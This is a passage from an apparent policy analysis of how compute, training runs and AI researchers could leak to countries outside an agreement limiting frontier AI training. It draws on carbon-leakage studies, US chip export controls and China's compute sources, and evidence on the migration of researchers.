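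A training limit would also be much stricter than a €10 carbon price. Companies under the EU's system could keep making the same products and emit less for each one. French manufacturers, for example, cut their emissions by 8% to 12% without reducing employment. Under a ban on training runs above a certain size, a developer couldn't pay a little more to continue and would have to stop, train smaller models or move elsewhere.

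The assumptions behind Babiker's extreme result also fit AI better than they fit heavy industry. Frontier AI has a few large developers that watch each other closely. Training costs are mostly fixed, so the cost per customer falls as a company gains customers, and users can switch to a foreign model without paying for shipping. If developers outside the agreement are less efficient, they may need more compute to train a comparable model, just as a dirtier factory emits more per tonne of metal. Leakage above 100%, measured in compute, is therefore easier to imagine in AI, although outside developers would still need enough chips and electricity.

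Electricity could be the tighter limit on relocation, because it is hard to move over long distances. In Gerlagh and Kuik's relocation model, factories use fuel from a national market and can't expand if the supply there is fixed. A country that takes years to connect a large data centre to its grid would host few relocated training runs at first, even if many developers wanted to move there.

### Chips that become cheaper

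If member countries buy fewer AI chips, the price falls and outsiders can buy more. Chip factories take years to build, so supply is nearly fixed in the short run, as in the top rows of the fuel-price table, and most of the chips that members give up would go to someone else. In the longer run, chipmakers that expect lower sales would build fewer factories, and leakage would fall. The formula describes small changes in demand, so it gives only the direction of the effect if members with most of the world's compute stop buying altogether.

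Chips differ from fuel in two important ways. A limit on training might not reduce chip purchases much, because members could use the same chips to run existing models for their customers. Also, much of the world's oil and coal lies in countries that never accepted a limit, whereas only a few places produce advanced chips. If those places joined an AI agreement, they could withhold spare chips from outsiders or make fewer, so the agreement would have a better chance of closing the fuel-price channel than any other.

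### Methods that outsiders would or wouldn't get

Climate policy can produce negative leakage because the parties develop more clean technology and outsiders copy it. With a limit on frontier training, negative leakage would instead come from outsiders having less to copy. The climate models simulate the spread of fuel-saving inventions, so they can't show how large the AI effect would be.

A limit on compute also gives developers a strong reason to get more out of each unit, much as a carbon price encourages factories to save fuel. But while fuel-saving methods help the climate when they spread, compute-saving methods could help a reckless outsider reach a dangerous capability with fewer chips. Because the outsider would need less compute, the leakage rate might even fall while the danger arrived sooner. An agreement that limited compute but left its members free to publish efficiency research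 could therefore undo some of its own benefit.

The labour-and-capital route to negative leakage probably also reverses for AI. A steelmaker that cuts emissions by hiring more workers and buying more equipment leaves fewer of both for its foreign rivals. But a developer that stops training AI models frees up chips, money and staff, some of which could go to those outside the agreement.

### Why the percentages don't carry over

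A forecast of 14% for carbon leakage reflects the cost of shipping steel, the response of coal mines to lower prices, and carbon charges that most factories could afford. None of these has a close equivalent in AI, so 14% isn't a reasonable starting guess for the leakage rate of an AI agreement. The way the rate depends on supply, mobility and the size of the coalition does carry over to AI.

Governments may also never get a good measurement of AI leakage. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared 261 regulated companies with 861 others over eight years and still couldn't rule out a leakage rate of 10%. Only a handful of developers train frontier models, and each does a few very large training runs. If an outside developer doubled its training after an agreement began, nobody could compare it with hundreds of similar developers to find out whether it would have done so anyway.

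## What chip export controls show about moving compute

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These export controls are the best available test of whether compute reaches a state that others want to exclude. But unlike an AI agreement, they deny chips to a rival without restraining anyone at home.

The controls therefore have no leakage rate in the sense used so far, because American developers cut nothing and there is no reduction to divide by. If anything, the controls gave American developers more compute. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, points out that chip and memory makers had far more orders in 2026 than they could fill, so the capacity used for Chinese orders would almost certainly have served American customers instead.

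This shortage also made the controls easier to enforce, since chipmakers could sell elsewhere the chips they couldn't sell to China. An agreement that limits training could face more evasion, because it might reduce chip sales at home.

### How much compute China obtained

Chinese companies made up for the missing chips by buying chips that middlemen had diverted from other countries, building data centres through subsidiaries abroad, renting capacity in other companies' data centres, and using chips made in China. They also bought some foreign chips legally.

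The fullest count of China's compute is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. It estimates that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of an H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. China's total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, separately estimates diverted chips, and King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) looks at rented capacity.

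| Source of compute, roughly to the end of 2025 | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally (ChinaTalk) | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Diverted chips (ChinaTalk) | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Diverted chips (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Subsidiaries abroad and rented capacity together (ChinaTalk) | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
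| Rented capacity (King) | Probably near 670,000 | 670,000 to 9 million |
| Chips made in China (ChinaTalk) | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |

Epoch AI estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways. First, it added up the allegations in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false claims and undiscovered cases. This gave a median estimate of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each was likely to sell, which gave a median of 700,000.

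The similarity between these estimates is less reassuring than it looks, partly because they share a source. CNAS, an American think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were diverted in 2024 (CNAS 2025). Epoch AI took much of its grey-market method from that work, and ChinaTalk built on the same figure. Two alleged schemes also account for about nine tenths of the compute in Epoch AI's list of cases. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 when news of one of them broke.

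Customs records offer a partial check independent of those cases. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale diversion, but trade records can also differ for innocent reasons.

Capacity abroad was probably the largest source, and most of it was legal. No estimate separates Chinese companies' own foreign data centres from the capacity they rent. King's upper figure of 9 million is all the compute that cloud companies had available to rent, which reflects how little anyone knows about their customers. ChinaTalk asked the four large American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would answer.

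Chinese customers also bought advanced chips legally. The 2022 controls covered chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia designed versions for China with slower connections and about the same speed. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers bought nearly 240,000 of them in the year before the US government tightened the rule. An AI agreement that defined restricted chips by their specifications would encourage chipmakers to design around it in the same way.

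### How well did the controls work?

The share of withheld compute that China replaced depends on how much it would have bought without the controls. If Chinese companies would have bought a fifth of the 20 million H100-equivalents, or 4 million, the controls withheld about 3.5 million, because the companies bought 460,000 legally. By ChinaTalk's figures, diverted chips and capacity abroad replaced 1.5 million of those, or 42%. If the companies would have bought only a tenth, the controls withheld about 1.5 million, and diverted chips and capacity abroad replaced nearly all of them. Both shares are too high if Chinese companies would have rented some capacity abroad anyway.

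China ended up with much less compute than the United States. King estimates that China will own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, diverted chips are unlikely to number in the millions needed to close the gap with the largest American cloud companies.

But an agreement meant to stop a single reckless developer has to do more than keep outsiders' total compute below its members'. Epoch AI's median estimate for diverted chips alone is about what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. The full 2.8 million is more than the roughly 1.7 million that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* attributes to OpenAI. So the controls left China with enough compute, on paper, for at least one frontier developer.

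Export controls did at least partly prevent the concentration of compute. The chips available to Chinese firms are spread across many companies and different countries, and they are of different types. Grey-market sellers often deal in dozens or hundreds at a time, and Nvidia won't service diverted chips. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese firms can use foreign capacity for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with distant data centres. This objection is weak because training needs fast connections among the chips but can tolerate a slow connection to the company's office. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

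### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Since 19 November 2026, an interim final rule has restricted access to chips as well as shipments of them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says it issued the rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls.

A supplier now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to give companies from listed countries more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 has about 16,000 units, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. The list covers Macau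 and 24 other countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A company counts as being from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese.

The limit is very low compared with frontier training. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the leading AI supercomputers had more than 100,000 chips by 2025. Separate data centres count as one if they share resources and workloads. The rule also covers customers elsewhere that train models for a company from a listed country. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

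Much of the enforcement falls on suppliers and data centre operators. If a foreign data centre operator can't or won't say who owns its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their operator later starts serving restricted customers (National Law Review, 2026). Operators that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

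The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Commerce has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. The threat resembles a trade measure against non-parties, except that these countries never had an agreement to join.

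It isn't clear that BIS has the authority to do all this. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access, and that Congress hasn't passed the bill. Opponents can therefore argue that BIS has taken a power it previously asked Congress for.

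BIS calls the new control a logical extension of the old ones. There is a case for this, because the licence applies to chips and their use, which BIS already regulates. BIS also says that some earlier arrangements already needed a licence, for example where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's statements about past arrangements significant but contestable.

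Nobody can yet measure the rule's effect, because existing arrangements can continue until February. The licence covers exports to foreign countries, so capacity that Chinese firms rent inside the United States may fall outside it. The United States took four years to restrict what was probably China's largest source of foreign compute, even though it already had an export-control agency and needed no other government's consent. Drafters of an AI agreement would therefore do better to cover rented compute from the start.

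### Who controls the supply chain

An advanced AI chip requires a design, a factory that can print extremely small circuits, and high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor. A few companies dominate each step. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes how the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the advanced silicon wafers and packages the processor and memory together. Epoch AI has also compared Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, with Nvidia at each step.

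| Step | Leading suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon (United States) | Huawei's newest AI chip has about half the speed of an H100 |
| Lithography machines, which print the circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | Cannot buy the most advanced machines and probably won't make its own before 2030 |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
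| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT is expanding, but makes far too little |

Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over some chips made abroad with American technology. This lets Washington control much of TSMC's output without a treaty.

Since every chip goes through all these steps, withholding one of them can stop new production. The Montreal Protocol's parties did not have this option, because many countries could make CFCs on their own. But a supplier coalition can do nothing about chips already delivered, which a developer can keep using for several years.

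Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could put the same pressure on the United States if it stayed outside an AI agreement that included them, by withholding the wafers, machines and memory that American developers need. But Taiwan and South Korea would be very unlikely to try, because they depend on American military protection.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Many of the suppliers already belong to Pax Silica, the American-led group on supply chains. KBS World's *Pax Silica* reports that eight countries joined the United States at the group's first summit in December 2025, and that two of them, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, didn't sign the founding declaration.

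On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Taiwan and the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based, were not among the first signatories. The US official leading the initiative expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026).

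The signatories could do a great deal to enforce a limit on training, but they haven't agreed on one. The text they signed, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits them to protecting sensitive technologies and reaffirms cooperation on enforcing their "respective policies", which leaves each government to decide what those policies are. It also proposes five working groups, two of them on promoting innovation and getting more industries to use AI.

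The new US rule shows how little the signatories have merged their controls. Singapore signed the declaration the same weekend that the US released the rule, which names Singapore as a high risk for diversion. The other four countries it names, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, aren't signatories.

Asked about the Pax Silica declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that Beijing opposed closed and exclusive groupings (VOA, 2026). Using Pax Silica to enforce an AI agreement would therefore probably make China even less likely to join the agreement.

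### How fast a training run could move abroad

The controls show how an excluded country gets compute. An agreement would also have to deal with its own developers, who might try to continue abroad. How quickly they could do so depends first on the chips available there. The time a training run takes is

$$t = \frac{C}{n \times p \times u},$$

where *C* is the number of operations in the run, *n* the number of chips, *p* the peak speed of each and *u* the share of that speed the developer actually achieves. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose a run needs 10²⁷ operations and the developer achieves 40% of peak speed.

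| Chips available (H100-equivalents) | Length of the run |
|---|---|
| 300,000 | 96 days |
| 100,000 | 289 days |
| 750 | 106 years |

A developer that moved from a site with 300,000 chips to one with 100,000 would need over six months longer to complete the same training run, even if the new site was ready and empty. The last row shows the size of the November limit, which would keep a single data centre from doing frontier training for a listed company but not from running existing models.

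Suitable sites abroad are scarce. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to *Geopolitics of AI*. If the same shares apply to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, all other countries together had about 3.6 million, or roughly twice what OpenAI has. Much of that already serves other customers. China's plans are especially hard to judge, and the Federal Reserve (2026) left them out of its chart of clusters planned to 2030 for lack of information.

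A developer could build a new site instead. By its own account, xAI took about four months in 2024 to install 100,000 Nvidia chips in a disused factory in Memphis, and it ran gas turbines while it waited for grid power. That was exceptionally fast, and the building already existed and xAI could get the chips. With four months of construction, the 289-day run in the table would finish after about 13 and a half months. A developer would therefore gain little by moving if it expected the agreement to last one year, but would have plenty of time if it expected five.

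Power is a bigger obstacle if the developer can't get the best chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, uses 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Matching OpenAI's compute would take 21 such sites, costing about $134 billion and using 3.6 gigawatts. Huawei would need about two years to make the chips at its 2026 production rate. So without American-designed chips, no country could quickly replace the compute a large frontier developer had left behind.

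### Relocation by members' own firms

A government has more power over a domestic company that moves abroad than over one that was always foreign. *Geopolitics of AI* reports that five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute. The United States could forbid them to host a restricted training run in any country, and forbid American AI developers to carry one out anywhere. To escape both rules, a developer would have to move the run, change its nationality and replace most of its cloud suppliers.

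Today's export controls wouldn't stop such a move, because they were written for a different purpose. They depend mainly on who the customer is and little on how large a model the customer trains. An American developer that wanted to train in Malaysia could get its chips without a licence under the exemption for recipients headquartered in the United States. An AI agreement would need a rule based on the training itself, wherever it happens and whoever does it.

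The November rule also formally removed a licence requirement for exporting the weights of certain advanced AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The Biden administration had issued that requirement in January 2025, but nobody enforced it. A developer that could send a half-trained model abroad would need to do only the remaining half of the training there, so an agreement would have to restrict the transfer of models as well as chips.

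With these changes, members could probably prevent their own firms from relocating, provided that the United States is a member. If it isn't, a developer from a member country could rent American computing capacity, which makes up most of the world's total. If it is, the remaining route would be for employees to leave and start again at a foreign company. That company would need its own chips, and its growth would be a different kind of leakage from relocation.

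### Growth by outsiders' own firms

Developers in a country outside the agreement don't have to move their compute. If China stayed out, a state project might pool 500,000 of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted. At the speeds assumed above, it could complete the 10²⁷-operation run in 58 days. In practice it would probably take much longer, because linking so many different chips is difficult and Huawei's software gets less performance out of each one. But the project would need no new chips, so a ban on further sales couldn't prevent it.

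Such a ban would matter more for later and larger runs. The computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that growth continued and an outsider kept a tenth of the market, in two and a half years the outsider would acquire as much compute each quarter as the whole world does now. How much it could acquire without foreign suppliers depends on its own chip industry.

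Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so Huawei's output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia. Huawei also depends on a shrinking stock of foreign memory. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If it also smuggled ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

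These figures compare Huawei with Nvidia, which keeps growing. Under an agreement that stopped frontier training, Huawei's absolute output would be the better measure, because the amount of compute needed for a dangerous training run doesn't depend on how much Nvidia produces.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese chip-making?

One argument is that export controls help China's chipmakers, because Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's best chips have to buy domestic ones, which gives the chipmakers revenue and customers to learn from. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 AI chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, and Epoch AI forecasts nearly double the 2025 figure for 2026. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as already running popular models and beginning to train new ones. According to Geopolitechs'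 *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive, who has an obvious interest in saying so, claims that domestic firms have largely overcome the American restrictions.

It's hard to know how much of this growth the controls caused. China had been developing its own AI chips for years before 2022, and demand for AI chips would have risen everywhere after the success of ChatGPT. China also restricted imports of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, after the US allowed sales to resume in July 2025, so it evidently wants its own chip industry even when it can buy foreign chips.

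Some of the progress is also less domestic than it appears. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4, a model that ran on Huawei's chips, and Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used them for some of the training. But Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that training has several stages, and that Huawei didn't specify whether its chips had done the most demanding one.

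The two sides are partly talking about different controls. A ban on finished chips increases demand for Chinese ones, while restrictions on lithography machines and memory limit how many chips Chinese factories can make. With both in place, Chinese chipmakers have more customers than they can supply, which is roughly the situation now. A coalition that withheld chips but kept selling the machines would give an outsider a reason to make its own chips and the equipment to do so.

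The suppliers' present lead could shrink over a decade, so an agreement meant to last until the 2040s couldn't count on it. Chinese factories are expected to make much more memory by 2030, and Huawei plans to stack processors vertically to compensate for its larger transistors. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Chinese chips were already catching up with Western ones in memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data in and out of memory.

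Some opponents of the controls would rather sell China enough chips to keep it dependent. American policy moved in that direction in January 2026, when BIS began to consider some sales to China case by case. The conditions, set out in the Federal Register, cap shipments of each chip at half the number sold for use in the United States. But *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so three million of them would also exceed everything ChinaTalk counted. If a coalition trying to delay a dangerous training run sold chips for this reason, it would be supplying the compute for that run now to weaken a chip industry that might supply it years later.

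## Whether AI researchers would move to non-members

Members of an agreement could forbid their companies to train frontier models anywhere in the world, but an employee could still resign and join a company in a non-member state. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, counts this among the dangers of a partial agreement. Its Technical Governance Team argues that so few people can advance the frontier that even a few departures would deprive members of talent and give non-members a disproportionate gain in dangerous expertise.

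### How many people matter

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), gives estimates for several groups.

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People whom the head of Amazon's AGI research lab would trust to build a frontier model with a huge compute budget | Under 150 |
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
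| Technical staff of the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

MIRI reached the figure of 5,000 by starting from the 2,708 contributors named in the announcements or technical reports of six leading models, then nearly doubling that number to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which don't publish enough detail. In announcing the draft, the MIRI Technical Governance Team put the number of people with the relevant skills "in the thousands or tens of thousands". In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate.

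If 5% of the 5,000 moved to a non-member, 250 people would go, more than the smallest group in the table, though they wouldn't all come from that group. Their effect would depend on where they went. The DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot reports in MIRI's count list 544 people in total, so China already has several experienced teams. Recruits from abroad would speed up its work, whereas a rich country with plenty of chips but few experts might be unable to start without them.

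### Where they work

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026, has the newest data on where AI researchers work. It covers 10,280 researchers, about 40% of those who had papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. According to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, 40.6% worked in China, up from 27.1% in 2022, while the share working in the United States fell from 46.4% to 34.2%.

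China did this mainly by training and keeping its own researchers. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) reports that 57% of the sample had taken their first degree in China, and that 69% of them worked there, up from 57% in 2022. That works out to 39% of the whole sample, so nearly everyone in the study who works in China also studied there. About half of China's gain since 2022 came from having more graduates in the sample, and half from keeping more of them.

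The United States depends much more on people from elsewhere. In the sample, 13% took their first degree there, so even if all of them stayed, at least three in five of the researchers working in the United States must have taken theirs abroad. If the United States joined an agreement, many could avoid it by going home, which is easier than moving to an unfamiliar country. About 1,800 researchers in the sample studied in China and work elsewhere. Ma told an interviewer that Chinese pay is now fairly close to Silicon Valley's.

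NeurIPS authors are an imperfect sample of the people who matter, because frontier developers keep much of their work secret and many authors have never worked on a large training run. But *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a study from Stanford and the Hoover Institution with similar findings. The study found that China now produces frontier-model researchers who have never trained, worked or published abroad, and is also drawing back people who spent years in American institutions.

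If the United States and China both joined an agreement, the researchers to watch would be those with ties to other countries. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, found that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than those two. They want mid-sized countries to build frontier models together and "call home" researchers to do it. The count covers the most-cited people listed under "machine learning" on Google Scholar, including a French researcher who has worked in California for twenty years. Such ties might give researchers a reason to move to a third country, but the count doesn't show that they already work in one or would move. Citation counts also favour people who wrote famous older papers over the engineers who run today's training.

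### How readily scientists move for policy reasons

Scientists respond to policy when moving is easy. Moretti and Wilson (2017), in *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, used American patent records from the late 1970s to 2010 to follow star scientists, the top 5% by number of patents. They compared how many moved between each pair of states before and after the states' taxes changed. When lower personal taxes raised take-home pay in one state by 1% relative to another, the number moving there each year eventually rose by about 1.8%. Moves rose only after the tax changes, which makes it more likely that taxes caused the increase.

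That percentage applies to the flow of movers, which is small compared with the number who stay. Suppose 100 star scientists a year move from one state to another, and relative pay in the second state rises by 5%. The flow would eventually increase to about 109 a year.

Research spending can shift much more. *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (Wilson, 2009) studied the tax credits that American states gave companies for research between 1981 and 2004. When a state reduced the cost of research by 1%, companies eventually did about 2.5% more of it there. But a similar reduction in other states lowered research in the first state by about as much, so nearly all of the increase came from other states. If restraint worked like a tax credit in reverse, leakage would be close to 100%. Companies can make much of this shift by choosing which laboratory to expand, without asking anyone to move.

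A restriction on the research itself is a closer precedent. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, compared later work by American and foreign scientists and estimated that American research fell 35% to 40% below the level they would have expected. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. The later recovery came from elite American institutions and from scientists who worked with partners abroad.

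At least one prominent stem-cell researcher, Roger Pedersen, left California for Cambridge in 2001, but scientists mostly adapted without emigrating. American scientists could still use private money, and in 2004 California voters approved $3 billion for the field. If an AI agreement banned the work outright, researchers could not turn to other funders at home, so more of them might leave. The agreement would also have to cover remote collaboration, because a researcher can advise a foreign team from home.

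Moving between American states is far easier than moving to a rival power. A scientist who leaves California for Texas needs no visa or new language, and can come back. Someone who left the United States for a Chinese frontier AI project might face prosecution on returning and lose any chance of a security clearance. *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2016) estimated that if a country let its top inventors keep 1% more of their income, the number of foreign top inventors there would rise by about 1%, but the number of domestic ones would rise by only about 0.03%. People who have already emigrated are much more willing to move again, which matters for the United States because so many of its AI researchers come from abroad.

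Even so, tax studies could understate the response to an AI agreement, because a tax rise takes a few per cent of a scientist's pay while a ban on frontier training would end the job. No study has measured how many people would join a rival power's project after losing such work.

International moves are also becoming less common. *Global Mobility of Highly Skilled Talent Falls Nearly 12%* (2026), by the consultancy BCG, tracks 221 million people with at least a bachelor's degree. In 2025, 3.3 million of them (1.5%) moved country, and moves by AI specialists fell by 12%. The data cover far more people than the few thousand who matter most here, but they show that the United Arab Emirates is catching up with Britain in attracting AI talent. The UAE also has the money to buy chips for the people it recruits.

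### What governments already do to hold researchers

China already restricts the movement of its leading AI staff. Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, a Bloomberg report from 28 September 2026, describes limits that began earlier in the year on foreign travel by top people at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Officials had recently told some founders and executives that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. The report relies on unnamed sources, who didn't know whether the rule covered every family. The ministry concerned did not respond.

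China has also written exit bans into law. Rules in force since 15 September allow the bans for citizens who endanger the country's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). InfoCom adds that the bans can last months or years for people who break export controls.

China has tried to stop companies as well as individuals from leaving. Manus, a start-up founded in China that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and main engineers to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December for about $2 billion. China began reviewing the sale in January. According to a Financial Times report cited in The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*, officials summoned two of the founders to Beijing in March, questioned them and told them they couldn't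 leave the country. On 27 April the government blocked the purchase and ordered the companies to undo it.

The companies complied. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reported the planned separation in August, and *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported on 1 September that it had taken effect. In August, RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* reported, citing the Financial Times, that Beijing planned to lift the founders' travel ban and that one of them expected to return to Singapore soon. It is unclear whether he has returned.

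Beijing stopped the sale to an American company but left Manus in Singapore, so it didn't reverse the original move. It had power over the founders only because they came when summoned. The case has probably had more effect on companies that haven't moved yet. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *What China’s blocking of Manus deal means for its AI start-ups* expect Chinese founders to choose between staying in China and setting up abroad from the start. Travel limits give engineers a similar reason to leave early in their careers, before they are important enough for the government to stop them.

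The United States mostly controls which foreigners come in and what they learn. It has long refused visas to some Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. Under its "deemed export" rule, a company may need a licence to share controlled technology with a foreigner, even inside the United States. Neither measure stops an American from taking a job in Beijing. Ma and Yang think visa barriers are probably one reason more Chinese graduates stay in China, so the barriers may have helped China.

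### What an agreement could offer or forbid

The mildest option is to pay researchers to do something else. MIRI cites as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, which began work in 1994 and gave former Soviet weapons scientists paid civilian projects so that they wouldn't sell their skills. Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed 602 Russian scientists. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, but those with Western grants were less likely to say so. The grants may explain only part of this difference, because scientists who win them probably have better prospects anyway. Scientists who would consider moving also might never do so.

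Paying 5,000 people $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year, more than twice what rich countries paid into the Montreal Protocol's fund in roughly its first sixteen years. That is a lot for a treaty body but affordable for governments that fear a catastrophe. The few hundred most valuable people would cost more each, because a non-member could concentrate its money on them. Many AI researchers are also already rich, unlike the Soviet scientists, who needed an income. Some of them might still accept work on AI safety if it came with enough compute.

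Members could also use visas to attract researchers from non-members. If China stayed out, for example, they could offer Chinese researchers residence, family visas and well-paid work that the agreement permits. This could produce negative leakage, since every expert who accepted would be unavailable to projects outside the agreement. The United States would have to relax some of its current immigration barriers, and its security agencies would worry about spies among the applicants. China's exit controls would also keep some of the most valuable researchers from leaving.

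A stronger option is to make it a crime to assist a foreign frontier project, wherever the person lives. MIRI's draft would bar members from funding, teaching or otherwise enabling prohibited research, and MIRI's team wants researchers to know that moving abroad would not protect them from arrest. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would reduce total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. For a field of 5,000 people, that would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 still at work. A state that wanted the researchers' expertise would have no reason to extradite them, so the threat of arrest would work best on people who hoped to return home.

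Limits on researchers leaving the country would be the most direct control and the hardest to justify. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets governments restrict the right to leave for national security, but the UN committee that interprets it said in 1999 that they can't stop people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. A general ban on foreign travel by machine-learning experts would be even harder to defend, because most of them hold no state secrets and have done nothing wrong. The United States has ratified the covenant, while China has signed but not ratified it.

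There are practical as well as moral objections to an exit ban. Scher considers whistleblowers one of the best ways to find a secret AI project, and MIRI's draft would offer them asylum. An engineer in a member state that was cheating could not accept that offer if the government had already confiscated her passport. Governments could also use lists of restricted researchers to punish critics. Because a treaty takes time to negotiate and ratify, people who expected an exit ban would have months or years to leave before it began.

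A limit on particular jobs would be easier to defend than a limit on travel. Companies and governments could require people taking jobs with access to the most sensitive methods to agree to a paid waiting period before working for a foreign developer. If non-members were advancing quickly, some of that knowledge would go out of date during a year's wait. But the wait would protect much less if members had stopped advancing and their last methods were still the best in the world.

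### What a researcher can do without compute

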